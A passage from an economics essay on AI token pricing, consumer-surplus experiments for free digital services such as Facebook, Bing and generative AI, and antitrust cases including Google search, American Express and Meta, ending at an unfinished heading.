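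*Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that several developers have also begun to vary their rates with demand, a form of peak-load pricing.

Business spending on tokens was flat in August and September, although use kept rising. In October, Ramp's measure of AI spending rose by 1.65 percent. This pattern looks like a price elasticity of about one, but demand was also changing for other reasons. For example, if the price falls by 20 percent and spending stays flat, token use rises by 25 percent. If use would have risen by 20 percent anyway, because of new models or new kinds of agent, the price elasticity is only about 0.2.

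Ramp's customers may not be typical either. Anthropic's total revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, which would be unlikely if spending were flat everywhere. Ramp's figures also depend heavily on a few large buyers, since 1 percent of firms provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39 percent and spending rose 8 percent. Those figures imply an elasticity of nearly 1.2, but the article gives no data source, and its figure for spending growth in October, 40 percent, is far above Ramp's.

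Much of the hope for faster growth depends on agents that work without supervision. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. If people still have to start and check most of the work, their working hours limit how much more AI they will use when it gets cheaper.

### Did costs or competition bring prices down?

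EconoTimes reports that the cost of renting three common types of AI chip rose 4 to 11 percent in November while token prices dropped, so cheaper chips do not explain the latest price falls. Sellers must have been getting more tokens from each chip, selling more from smaller models, or accepting lower margins.

Du claims to have separated the causes of the cost reduction over a longer period, attributing 103.7 percent to a productivity residual and −0.9 percent to chips. A share above 100 percent is possible if other costs rose. But Du doesn't explain how these shares were calculated, and the dataset contains prices and training costs but not what companies spend to run their models.

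Suppose a token's price falls from $10 to $4 per million while its running cost falls from $4 to $3. Of the $6 fall in price, $5 is a reduction in the seller's margin. A calculation that compares only token prices with chip prices would attribute almost all of the fall to better technology. Du's other measure of productivity has the same weakness, because it uses a model's price as the input and its quality score as the output. Du also argues that competition sped up the decline after May 2024, which could not be true if technology explained all of it.

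Du also found, in a sample of 18 models, that a model with a 1 percent higher training cost had a 0.43 percent higher price, and concluded that sellers pass on part of their training costs. Models that cost more to train are often larger and better, so they cost more to run and customers will pay more for them. The finding is therefore consistent with the rule that fixed costs don't change the most profitable price.

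One argument that competition is growing is that the market has become less concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Du estimated that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du had no sales volumes and used proxies for market shares, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. The 2023 American merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, though Du calls 2,086 moderately concentrated.

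Sales look more concentrated among suppliers within a single use than overall. On OpenRouter in 2025, the concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was nearly 8,000 for translation, about the same as in a market where one firm has 89 percent of sales and another has the rest. But even a supplier with most of the sales may be unable to raise its price much if customers leave within months, as programmers did when better coding models appeared.

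### Token prices and task prices

The price of a task customers want done, such as fixing a bug or checking a contract, can rise while the price per token falls. Caching is one reason. Suppose a provider charges $4 per million new input tokens and 40 cents per million reused ones. Sending a model a 50,000-token file once costs 20 cents. If an agent sends the same file in ten requests, the total nearly doubles to 38 cents, but the average price falls by 81 percent to 76 cents per million tokens.

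Longer reasoning has a similar effect. This invented example compares three models that can attempt to fix the same bug:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10.00 | 10,000 | 10 cents | 20% | 50 cents |
| This year's best | $4.00 | 100,000 | 40 cents | 80% | 50 cents |
| This year's cheap model | $0.10 | 10,000 | 0.1 cents | 20% | 0.5 cents |

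From one best model to the next, the price per token fell by 60 percent, the price per attempt quadrupled and the price per fix stayed the same. The price of last year's level of capability fell by 99 percent. All four figures are correct, but they measure different prices, and official statisticians have to choose among them when they measure AI prices.

The table leaves out the cost of checking each attempt, which is the only reason the cheap model appears to be by far the best buy. If each check takes $5 of an engineer's time, a fix costs about $25 with the cheap model and $6.75 with this year's best model. A customer may therefore reasonably pay 40 times as much per token for a more reliable model. This could partly explain why firms pass up cheap open-weight models, and why they might accept them for work that software can check.

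### A commodity or a differentiated product?

Roytburg describes tokens as becoming as interchangeable as salt or wheat. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi argues the opposite, mainly because buyers have kept paying much more for closed models than for open models with the same scores. Falling prices alone don't show which view is right, because the prices of differentiated products also fall when they become cheaper to make. Lisk (2026) also warns against treating lower prices as proof that models are interchangeable.

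A better test is whether a seller can charge more than its rivals and keep its customers. In September, Ramp's customers paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. In October, 44.8 percent of them were paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent were paying OpenAI. A wheat farmer who charged nearly twice as much as other farmers would lose his customers. Part of the price gap, though, may be because Anthropic's customers choose larger models.

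The commodity description fits the business of running a particular open-weight model fairly well. Making models is closer to the car industry, except that a lead lasts months instead of years. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of spending from one company to another. A model maker therefore has some power over its price, but has to keep spending on new models to retain that power.

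How well one model can substitute for another also depends on the task. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example in which one provider charges 6 cents per token at a cost of 1 cent, and another charges 7 cents at a cost of 4 cents. If both do the task equally well, the customer chooses the first and pays 6 cents. If the providers had to bid for that task, the first could win by charging just under 4 cents, because the second would lose money at any price below 4 cents.

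Rontogiannis and colleagues designed an auction that works this way and tested it with open-weight models on mathematics and question answering. On some tasks, the winning provider earned little more than its cost. On other tasks, no rival of adequate quality could do the work at close to the winner's cost, and customers could pay more than at a fixed price per token.

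## Experiments on switching and on the value of free services

Most people use search engines, email and social networks without paying, so economists lack the price changes and spending data they usually rely on to study demand. They can't see how many users a higher price would drive away, or use spending as a lower limit on what the service is worth. Auction sites are easier to study, because bidders reveal something about what they would pay. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay users gained a median of $4 of consumer surplus per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total.

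Because free services have no price, researchers can estimate their value by paying people to change what they use. The payment people require to stop using a service measures how much more they value it than whatever they would do without it, while the payment they require to switch to a particular rival measures only how much more they value it than that rival. The two amounts can differ greatly.

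### Paying people to stop

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set time in return for a payment. The payment varied from person to person, so the share who refused each amount traces out a demand curve. The median value is the amount that half of users would refuse. Because the service is free, the smallest payment a user would accept equals their whole consumer surplus from it.

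The median user in the Facebook experiment needed about $48 to give up the site for a month. The choice was binding, and participants were paid only if they stayed off Facebook. No better offer followed, so someone willing to leave for $40 had nothing to gain by refusing $50.

The questions about whole categories of service were hypothetical. According to MIT Sloan, the median user would need $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Few people have lived without search engines recently enough to know what it would be like, and a careless answer had no consequences for the respondent.

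Brynjolfsson and others later ran a study of ten digital goods with Facebook's owner, Meta, that relied less on large hypothetical sums. According to Stanford GSB, the researchers ranked the goods by how reluctant people were to give up each one for a month. Google Search came first, ahead of meeting friends in person, followed by YouTube and Google Maps. Twitter and Snapchat came last. The researchers then used the payments people would accept for leaving Facebook to put dollar values on the other goods, so those values are extrapolated from one service.

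The length of the break matters too. In three auctions with real money, *How much is social media worth?* found that the average user wanted more than $1,000 to close a Facebook account for a year. Twelve times the $48 median for one month is $576. Part of the difference arises because a few very attached users raise an average but not a median. People may also want more money for a year away than for twelve separate months because they can put off some of what they do on Facebook for a few weeks, but not for a year.

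### Accepting money and paying it

People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. One reason is that they can accept any sum but can pay only what they have. The median amounts people wanted for giving up search, email and maps add up to $29,592 a year, which many people could not pay.

Economists generally prefer the higher figure, willingness to accept, for valuing something people already have. It is a reasonable measure of how much users would lose if the service disappeared, but a poor guide to what a company could charge, which depends on willingness to pay.

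Adding the three medians is also doubtful because respondents valued each service on the assumption that they would keep the others. Someone who loses digital maps can search for directions, and someone who loses search can email a friend for an answer. Losing all three at once could be worse than the separate losses combined.

### A month without Facebook

Measuring value by willingness to accept also means assuming that whatever people want to keep is good for them. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by paying a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median participant wanted about $100 to do so, roughly double the earlier figure, but the study recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day.

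People who left Facebook spent less time online overall. They watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends, so some of the closest substitutes for Facebook were not digital platforms. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported somewhat higher well-being. They kept using Facebook less after the experiment, and the payment they wanted for staying off it another four weeks fell by up to 14 percent.

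Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. The fall in how much people valued Facebook is modest, though, and may have occurred because they missed it less than they expected or because a month away weakened a habit. The rise in well-being doesn't settle whether they were better off without Facebook, since they also lost something they may have valued, such as news. The experiment compared only people willing to leave for $102 or less, so it provides little evidence about the most attached users.

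### When everyone else leaves

In all these experiments, one person leaves while their friends stay. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the payment compensates that person for losing access to a network that still has all its other users, so it doesn't measure how much better off people are because the network exists.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used incentivised experiments to measure how college students value TikTok and Instagram. In the 2023 version of the paper, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed, but they would pay $28 and $10 respectively for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Students without accounts would pay more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

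The two TikTok figures are consistent. If TikTok's existence makes the average user $28 worse off, and quitting while others stay would make that user another $59 worse off, the user would end up about $87 worse off than in a world without TikTok. Most of the $59 may therefore be the harm of being left out, and the usual method counts that harm, which TikTok creates, as a benefit.

Users differ widely around these averages. By this measure, 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist, but many others would be worse off. College students may also care more than most people about what their friends are doing. The result is much less likely to apply to maps or search, because a person who doesn't use Google Maps loses nothing when a friend does.

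### Paying Google users to try Bing

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, even though anyone can use Microsoft's Bing for free. Users may stay with Google because it is better, because they wrongly think it is better, because switching is a nuisance, or because they never think about switching. Market shares alone can't distinguish these reasons, so *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment designed to do so.

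They recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96 percent of whom used Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share at first | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 1% | 1% |
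| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% | 40% |

The shares cover everyone in each group, including people who turned the money down. The later figures are from the end of the two-month experiment, except for Bing's 40 percent share in the default-change group, which had settled at that level after about four weeks.

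The active-choice group had help with the settings and had to think about the decision, but almost all still chose Google. Inconvenience therefore did not keep them on Google, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching search engines is negligible.

By contrast, 33 percent of the people who had switched to Bing for two weeks kept it when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Of those who stayed, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said that they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). Bing users who tried Google were no more likely to choose it afterwards than Bing users whom the researchers had simply asked to choose, so Bing users apparently already knew what Google was like.

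In one treatment, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the participants using Bing. Their opinion of how relevant Bing's links were hardly improved, while other participants' opinion rose. Google users seem to have underestimated Bing, expecting its results to be about as relevant as they are in reverse order. But the reversal reduced Bing's market share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the effect might be anywhere from nothing to about 9 points.

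The default-change group shows the effect of inattention. Nobody reminded its members to reconsider, and far more of them were still using Bing at the end than members of the switch-bonus group. In the exit survey, 38 percent of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42 percent had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they have.

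Most users also think Google is better, even after trying Bing. In the study's model, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of the desktop market from 11 to 24 percent and benefit the average consumer by $6 a year. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost the average consumer $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. A large shift in market share can therefore leave users worse off, which complicates the choice of remedies in the US case against Google.

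The payments also give a rough demand curve. Bing's share during the two weeks was 31 percent when the researchers offered $1, 64 percent at $10 and 74 percent at $25. Many people are close to indifferent between the two search engines, but about a quarter would not switch for $25.

These figures don't show what Google could charge, because turning down $25 from a researcher is much easier than paying $650 a year for something that used to be free. If refusing $25 did mean being willing to pay $25, Google would earn 69 cents per current user every two weeks at a price of $1, $3.60 at $10 and $6.50 at $25, so it would do best by charging $25 or more.

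The experiment also left out phones, where changing the default may be harder. Its participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10.

### What users would accept to give up AI

The sales data in the previous section cover developers who buy tokens but not people who use chatbots, mostly for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would accept a hypothetical offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, again through Prolific.

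The average value users placed on AI rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. The median rose from about $3 to about $11, so half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less. With 115 million adult users, the average implies a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from having more users.

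The gap between the average and the median makes the total fragile. Collis has presented the answers behind an earlier estimate for 2024:

| Offer for one month | Share who would refuse it | Amount added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

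The last column is the area under the demand curve between one offer and the next. Between $150 and $400, for example, about 20 percent of users on average would refuse the offer, and 20 percent of $250 is about $50. The column adds up to $98, half of it from the last row.

The calculation counts the 12.2 percent who refused $400 as valuing AI at exactly $400. If they actually valued it at $1,000, the average would be $171. If they refused because they disliked the question and would have refused any sum, excluding them would give an average of $56.

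Even at $56 a month each, the 82.3 million users in 2024 would have had a surplus of about $55 billion that year. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that four leading AI companies earned roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024. Users therefore probably got far more value from these tools than they paid for, unless people greatly exaggerate in hypothetical surveys.

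*PRISM-X* (2026) avoids two of the objections by asking people what they would pay and using their answers to decide whether they can subscribe. Participants have a conversation with each of four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid is at least the cost of supplying it can subscribe at that cost. If an assistant costs £3 a week to supply and is worth £5 to someone, they would get it for £3 by bidding £5 but miss out by bidding £2, so they have no reason to bid less than its true value to them. But a bid after one conversation mostly reflects first impressions, and the search experiment found that two weeks of use can change people's minds.

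Choices between subscription plans measure the value of an upgrade rather than the value of the whole service. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) asked 306 Americans to imagine choosing between a limited free ChatGPT plan with an older model and a full plan for $20 a month. Some were also offered a free plan with advertisements and the latest model. Someone who picks the limited plan may value ChatGPT highly but think the upgrade is worth less than $20 a month.

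### One service or the whole category

The typical user values search highly but places little value on Google's advantage over Bing. The median user said they would need $17,530 to go without any search engine for a year. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year. The first figure is hypothetical and the second comes from real payments, but that difference can hardly explain a 200-fold gap.

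The surveys of AI users measure only the value of AI tools as a group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. That is possible, but similar values don't establish it, because they asked people about losing every tool at once. A ChatGPT user and a Gemini user might both ask for $50 to give up all AI tools, even if each would refuse to switch to the other's tool.

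A little evidence on what people use instead of AI models comes from a study, described by Digital Today, in which people had to do without them. They found it tedious to go back to rewording searches and piecing together the results, and felt that asking other people for help was an imposition. Some put off work until they could use AI again. For them, an ordinary search engine was a poor substitute, but another AI model might have worked as well as the one they normally used.

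An experiment like the one with Bing could test this directly by paying ChatGPT users to use Claude for a month and then letting them choose between the two. It would show how many people could switch happily, and how many don't switch because they have never tried Claude. It would not show what happens when a company raises its price for everyone, because rivals might then raise theirs, and colleagues who share files and prompts might all switch together. A large consumer surplus also doesn't show that a company has market power. Even if a service is worth thousands of dollars a year to each user, the company can't charge much for it if a free rival is nearly as good.

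## Competition cases and the regulation of digital firms

American and European law allow a firm to dominate a market by offering a better product or a lower price, but not to keep rivals out by other means. To apply this rule, judges have to work out which products compete with one another and how much power a firm has over its customers. Economists designed the usual tests for goods that customers pay for and that cost something to produce.

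### A small price rise

Economists use the SSNIP test, short for "small but significant non-transitory increase in price", to decide which products form a market. They imagine that one firm controls every product in a group and permanently raises their prices by 5 to 10 percent. If the rise would be profitable, the group is a market. If too many buyers would leave, economists add the products those buyers would switch to and repeat the test. Norton Rose Fulbright's *European Commission adopts revised market definition notice* describes the test as a search for the smallest market in which such a rise would be profitable.

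The result depends heavily on m, the seller's margin as a share of its price. If the seller raises its price by a share s, it earns m + s of the original price on each sale instead of m, so it gains if it loses less than s/(m + s) of its sales. With a margin of 20 percent, a 5 percent rise is profitable if the seller loses less than a fifth of its sales. The $10 million program from the earlier example sells for $50.50 and costs $1 to copy, so a 5 percent rise is profitable only if the seller loses less than 4.9 percent of its sales.

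That program has no rivals, yet it fails the test. The firm already charges the most profitable price, so a 5 percent rise, which would lose 5.1 percent of sales, would reduce profit. American lawyers call the mistake of starting from a monopoly price the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court cleared du Pont of monopolising cellophane because buyers would switch to other wrapping materials. If economists start instead from the program's break-even price of $12.42, a 5 percent rise adds about $470,000 to profit, and the program counts as a market. The firm could not survive at its marginal cost of $1 a copy, the starting price that the factory model suggests.

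The SSNIP test cannot be applied to a free service, since 5 percent of zero is zero. In February 2024 the European Commission replaced its 1997 market definition notice, a change that Eben (2024), in *The New Market Definition Notice*, welcomed as overdue. HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024) explains that the Commission now treats the test mainly as a way to think about evidence and has no duty to apply it. For free products, the Commission can ask how many users would leave after a small but lasting fall in quality.

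Copenhagen Economics' *Quality* warns that quality is hard to measure. A search engine could show more advertisements or take longer to answer, but nobody can say which change makes it 5 percent worse. Economists could ask what payment users would need to accept the change, but if the answer were $1 a month, there would be no price to compare it with. The Cellophane fallacy also applies, because a monopolist may already show so many advertisements that users are close to leaving.

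With platforms, regulators must also decide whom to count as customers. According to CMS's *Revised European Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market*, the Commission may define one market for the whole platform or a separate market for each group of users, depending on the case.

### Selling below cost

Price cuts usually benefit buyers, so courts need a way to recognise the rare cut meant to drive out a rival. In *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (1975), the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed making prices below short-run marginal cost illegal. Such a price loses money on the last unit and can drive out a rival that is just as efficient. Because company accounts rarely show marginal cost, Areeda and Turner suggested using average variable cost instead.

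Average variable cost and marginal cost can differ widely even in a factory. At ten chairs a day, the chair factory has an average variable cost of $10 and a marginal cost of $20, so it could charge $11 and pass a test based on average variable cost while pricing below marginal cost.

The Supreme Court held in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that someone who complains of predatory pricing in America must show a reasonable prospect that the seller will recoup its losses, in addition to a price below cost. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had introduced cheap generic cigarettes. It accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own generics at a loss for 18 months to make Liggett raise its prices. The Court accepted that there was evidence of sales below cost. But Brown & Williamson could have recovered its losses only if several large cigarette makers had kept prices high without an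 agreement, and the Court thought this too unlikely. The Court did not decide which cost to use, because both companies had accepted average variable cost.

European courts don't require proof of recoupment. They generally treat prices below average variable cost as abusive, and prices between that and average total cost as abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

Software firms rarely fail these tests. The firm with the $10 million program could cut its price to $1.50 and still charge more than its marginal cost. A rival that had yet to write its own program would need to charge at least $12.42 a copy, even if it had the whole market to itself.

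An AI company, by contrast, can easily sell below cost because each answer uses computing power. Suppose a million tokens take 20 cents of electricity and $1.80 of chip rental, and training the model adds $1 when its cost is spread over all sales. When the chips are running at capacity, other customers would pay $4 for those tokens.

| Cost the court counts | Cost per million tokens | Price of $1.50 | Price of $2.50 |
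|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only, if chips are idle | $0.20 | Above cost | Above cost |
| Electricity and chips | $2.00 | Below cost | Above cost |
| Electricity, chips and training | $3.00 | Below cost | Below cost |
| What other customers would pay | $4.00 | Below cost | Below cost |

The best measure is probably avoidable cost, which is what the company would have saved by not making the sales in question. Training costs then count only if the company trained the model to make those sales. Chip costs count if the company could have rented fewer chips over the period being examined. An AI company that contracts for chips a year or more ahead can't avoid their cost this month, but it can over three years. Courts could use the length of the alleged price war as the period, though a company locked into long contracts could then cut prices very low for a few months without pricing below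 avoidable cost.

American judges have been reluctant to count opportunity cost. The Justice Department accused American Airlines of adding flights on routes from Dallas to drive out small carriers. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2003, partly because one of the government's tests was in effect a test of whether the airline had given up profit. The judges have a good reason to be reluctant, since a firm may also give up profit today simply to win new customers.

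Recoupment is likely to be the harder part to prove against an AI company. If the company sells 100 trillion tokens in a year at a loss of 50 cents per million, it loses $50 million. It could recover this in six months by charging $1 per million tokens above the competitive price at the same annual volume. But new models and open-weight rivals arrive so often that it would struggle to keep its price that high. Recoupment is more plausible if the company can make customers dependent on something harder to replace, such as a coding tool that holds their settings and work history.

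### American Express and the two sides of a card

American Express's contracts stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. The Justice Department and several states sued in 2010. The economic question became whether harm to shops was enough to find the contracts illegal, or the government also had to consider the effects on cardholders.

The government's main evidence was that American Express had raised its fees to shops 20 times between 2005 and 2010 without losing many of them. A trial judge ruled against the company, but the Supreme Court ruled for it, five votes to four, in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The majority defined a single market for credit-card transactions. The fee increases averaged about 9 cents on a $100 purchase, and the fees helped pay for cardholders' rewards. The majority also noted that the value of credit-card transactions grew by 30 percent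 between 2008 and 2013.

The majority was right that a price on one side of a platform can mislead, as Rochet and Tirole's theory implies. But its evidence on output was weak, because card use might have grown even faster without the contracts. The trial judge also found that extra rewards did not fully offset the higher fees. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the shops' evidence should have been enough. Shops may pass on card fees in prices that everyone pays, so some of the cost can fall on people who pay cash and receive no rewards.

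The majority also wrote that only another two-sided platform can compete with a two-sided platform for transactions. In 2020, a Delaware judge relied on this when he allowed the travel booking platform Sabre to buy Farelogix, which served only airlines. He did so despite finding evidence that the companies saw each other as competitors. The merger later collapsed, and an appeals court vacated the decision.

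*American Express* remains binding in December 2026, but lawyers disagree about how far it extends. The US Department of Justice argues in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that the decision applies only to platforms where both sides join in one simultaneous transaction, and so not to Google Search.

### A free search engine and a paid default

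Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results, in a case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020. Google's market power over people who search wasn't obvious, because they pay nothing and can switch to another search engine in seconds.

Google argued that it competes with every site that answers questions, including Amazon and TikTok. It cited a 2020 survey in which 58 percent of people said they start shopping searches on Amazon and 25 percent on Google. Mehta rejected this broader market because about 80 percent of Google's queries are non-commercial, and no specialised site can answer all of them. He gave little weight to evidence that people use both Google and Amazon, since searching is free and using both is easy. Google's own research found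 that people who started using shopping and travel sites tended to search more on Google, which suggests that the services are complements.

Google had 89.2 percent of general searches, and Bing had 5.5 percent. Mehta also had evidence that came close to a real SSNIP test. Google had raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, without considering competitors' prices. A 2020 Google study also found that the company would not lose search revenue if it made search significantly worse. The study resembles the European quality test, although a firm can keep its revenue while losing some users.

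The US Department of Justice summarises Mehta's findings on how Google used contracts with phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to keep its position. In 2021, Google paid these companies $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through the places these contracts covered.

The contracts also gave Google more data about what people search for and click on, which it used to improve its results. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60 percent of queries itself but closed within four years, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users.

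Google says it won by having the better product. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its brief: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and that the contracts were not the only reason for its dominance. The experiment with Bing suggests that Google's quality and users' inattention both matter. Defaults therefore probably protected some of Google's share, but Mehta did not estimate how much and ruled that the law did not require him to.

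In September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, so the appeals court has not ruled yet.

### AI as a competitor to search

No witness at the first Google trial described AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing on remedies did. In his remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to look for information they would once have sought through a search engine. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

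Mehta nonetheless concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since the company began putting AI-written answers above its results. People rarely used chatbots to find a particular website or to shop, and Google earns much of its money from shopping searches.

Mehta used AI as a reason to be more lenient with Google in some ways and stricter in others. He thought AI companies were better placed than older search engines to compete with Google for default contracts, which made him more willing to let Google keep paying for them. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google the most severe remedies. But Mehta also banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app and let AI companies that plan to compete in search ask for Google's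 data.

These decisions are consistent because a product can threaten a monopoly before it is a close substitute. The risk is that the threat never becomes real competition. The US Department of Justice argues that Google could use its search profits to secure the default placements that AI companies need.

### Meta and the arrival of TikTok

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020, accusing it of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. These prices come from Shopifreaks' *FTC asks D.C. Circuit appeals court to revive its monopoly case* (2026). The FTC defined the market as personal social networking, meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta had few rivals in that market, but it had strong ones if the market also included YouTube and TikTok.

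Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not have a monopoly, relying on evidence of what people did when they couldn't use an app. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021, people spent more time on YouTube and TikTok. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Instagram and Facebook. John List, an economist working for Meta, also ran an experiment that paid people to spend less time on Meta's apps. They moved more of that time to TikTok and YouTube than to Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's main competitor.

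Meta's apps had also changed. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's.

This evidence is useful for showing how people spend spare time, but weaker on network effects. An experiment that pays individuals would miss a rival that people would like if their friends moved too. An outage affects everyone at once, but a few hours is too short for friends to settle somewhere else. The evidence also dates from after Meta made its apps more like TikTok, so it can't establish how closely they competed in 2012.

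Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes an FTC spokesperson's claim that Meta's power was on full display in 2020. The FTC now argues that Judge Boasberg should have assessed Meta's position as of the date the agency sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). It filed a further brief in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026), and the appeal is still pending.

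### Controlling prices

Governments have long limited the prices of electricity and water companies so that customers pay roughly the average cost. This is hard to do for a search engine, which charges users nothing and sells its advertisements by auction. It would also be hard for AI models. Average token prices fell by about half within months in 2026, so a cap based on the previous year's costs might be above the market price by the time it took effect.

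Price control is easier when a single, stable fee causes the problem. In 2015, the EU capped the fees that banks pay each other on card payments at 0.2 percent for debit cards and 0.3 percent for credit cards. But controlling the price on one side of a market can raise it on the other. After the United States capped debit card fees in 2011, the affected banks recovered some of the lost revenue by charging more for current accounts.

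The EU is also controlling prices in cloud computing. From January 2027, its Data Act will prohibit cloud companies from charging customers to switch to another provider. This may help AI companies, which might otherwise have to pay to move large amounts of data to a provider with cheaper chips.

### Sharing data and connecting services

Sharing Google's data is a natural remedy because the data is non-rival. Mehta's order requires Google to give qualified competitors a copy of some of its search index and some data on how people use its results. Google must also supply them with search results and advertisements on ordinary commercial terms while they build their own systems. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries, and the limit falls over the rest of the five-year term.

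This limit addresses an old problem with non-rival goods. If rivals could always use Google's results, they would have little reason to build their own, and Google would have less reason to improve them. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that the order forces Google to share without evidence that sharing will repair any specific harm. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google and the government are still arguing over how to carry out the order, so nobody can yet measure its effect.

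Interoperability rules make a large network compatible with its rivals. In Katz and Shapiro's theory, this can benefit users while hurting the dominant firm. Meta began connecting WhatsApp to other messaging apps in Europe in late 2025, but only two small apps took part at first, too few to test the theory. The rules can also delay new products. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until 2025 and blamed the EU's interoperability requirements, though critics suspected it was also pressuring regulators.

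### Defaults, tying and break-ups

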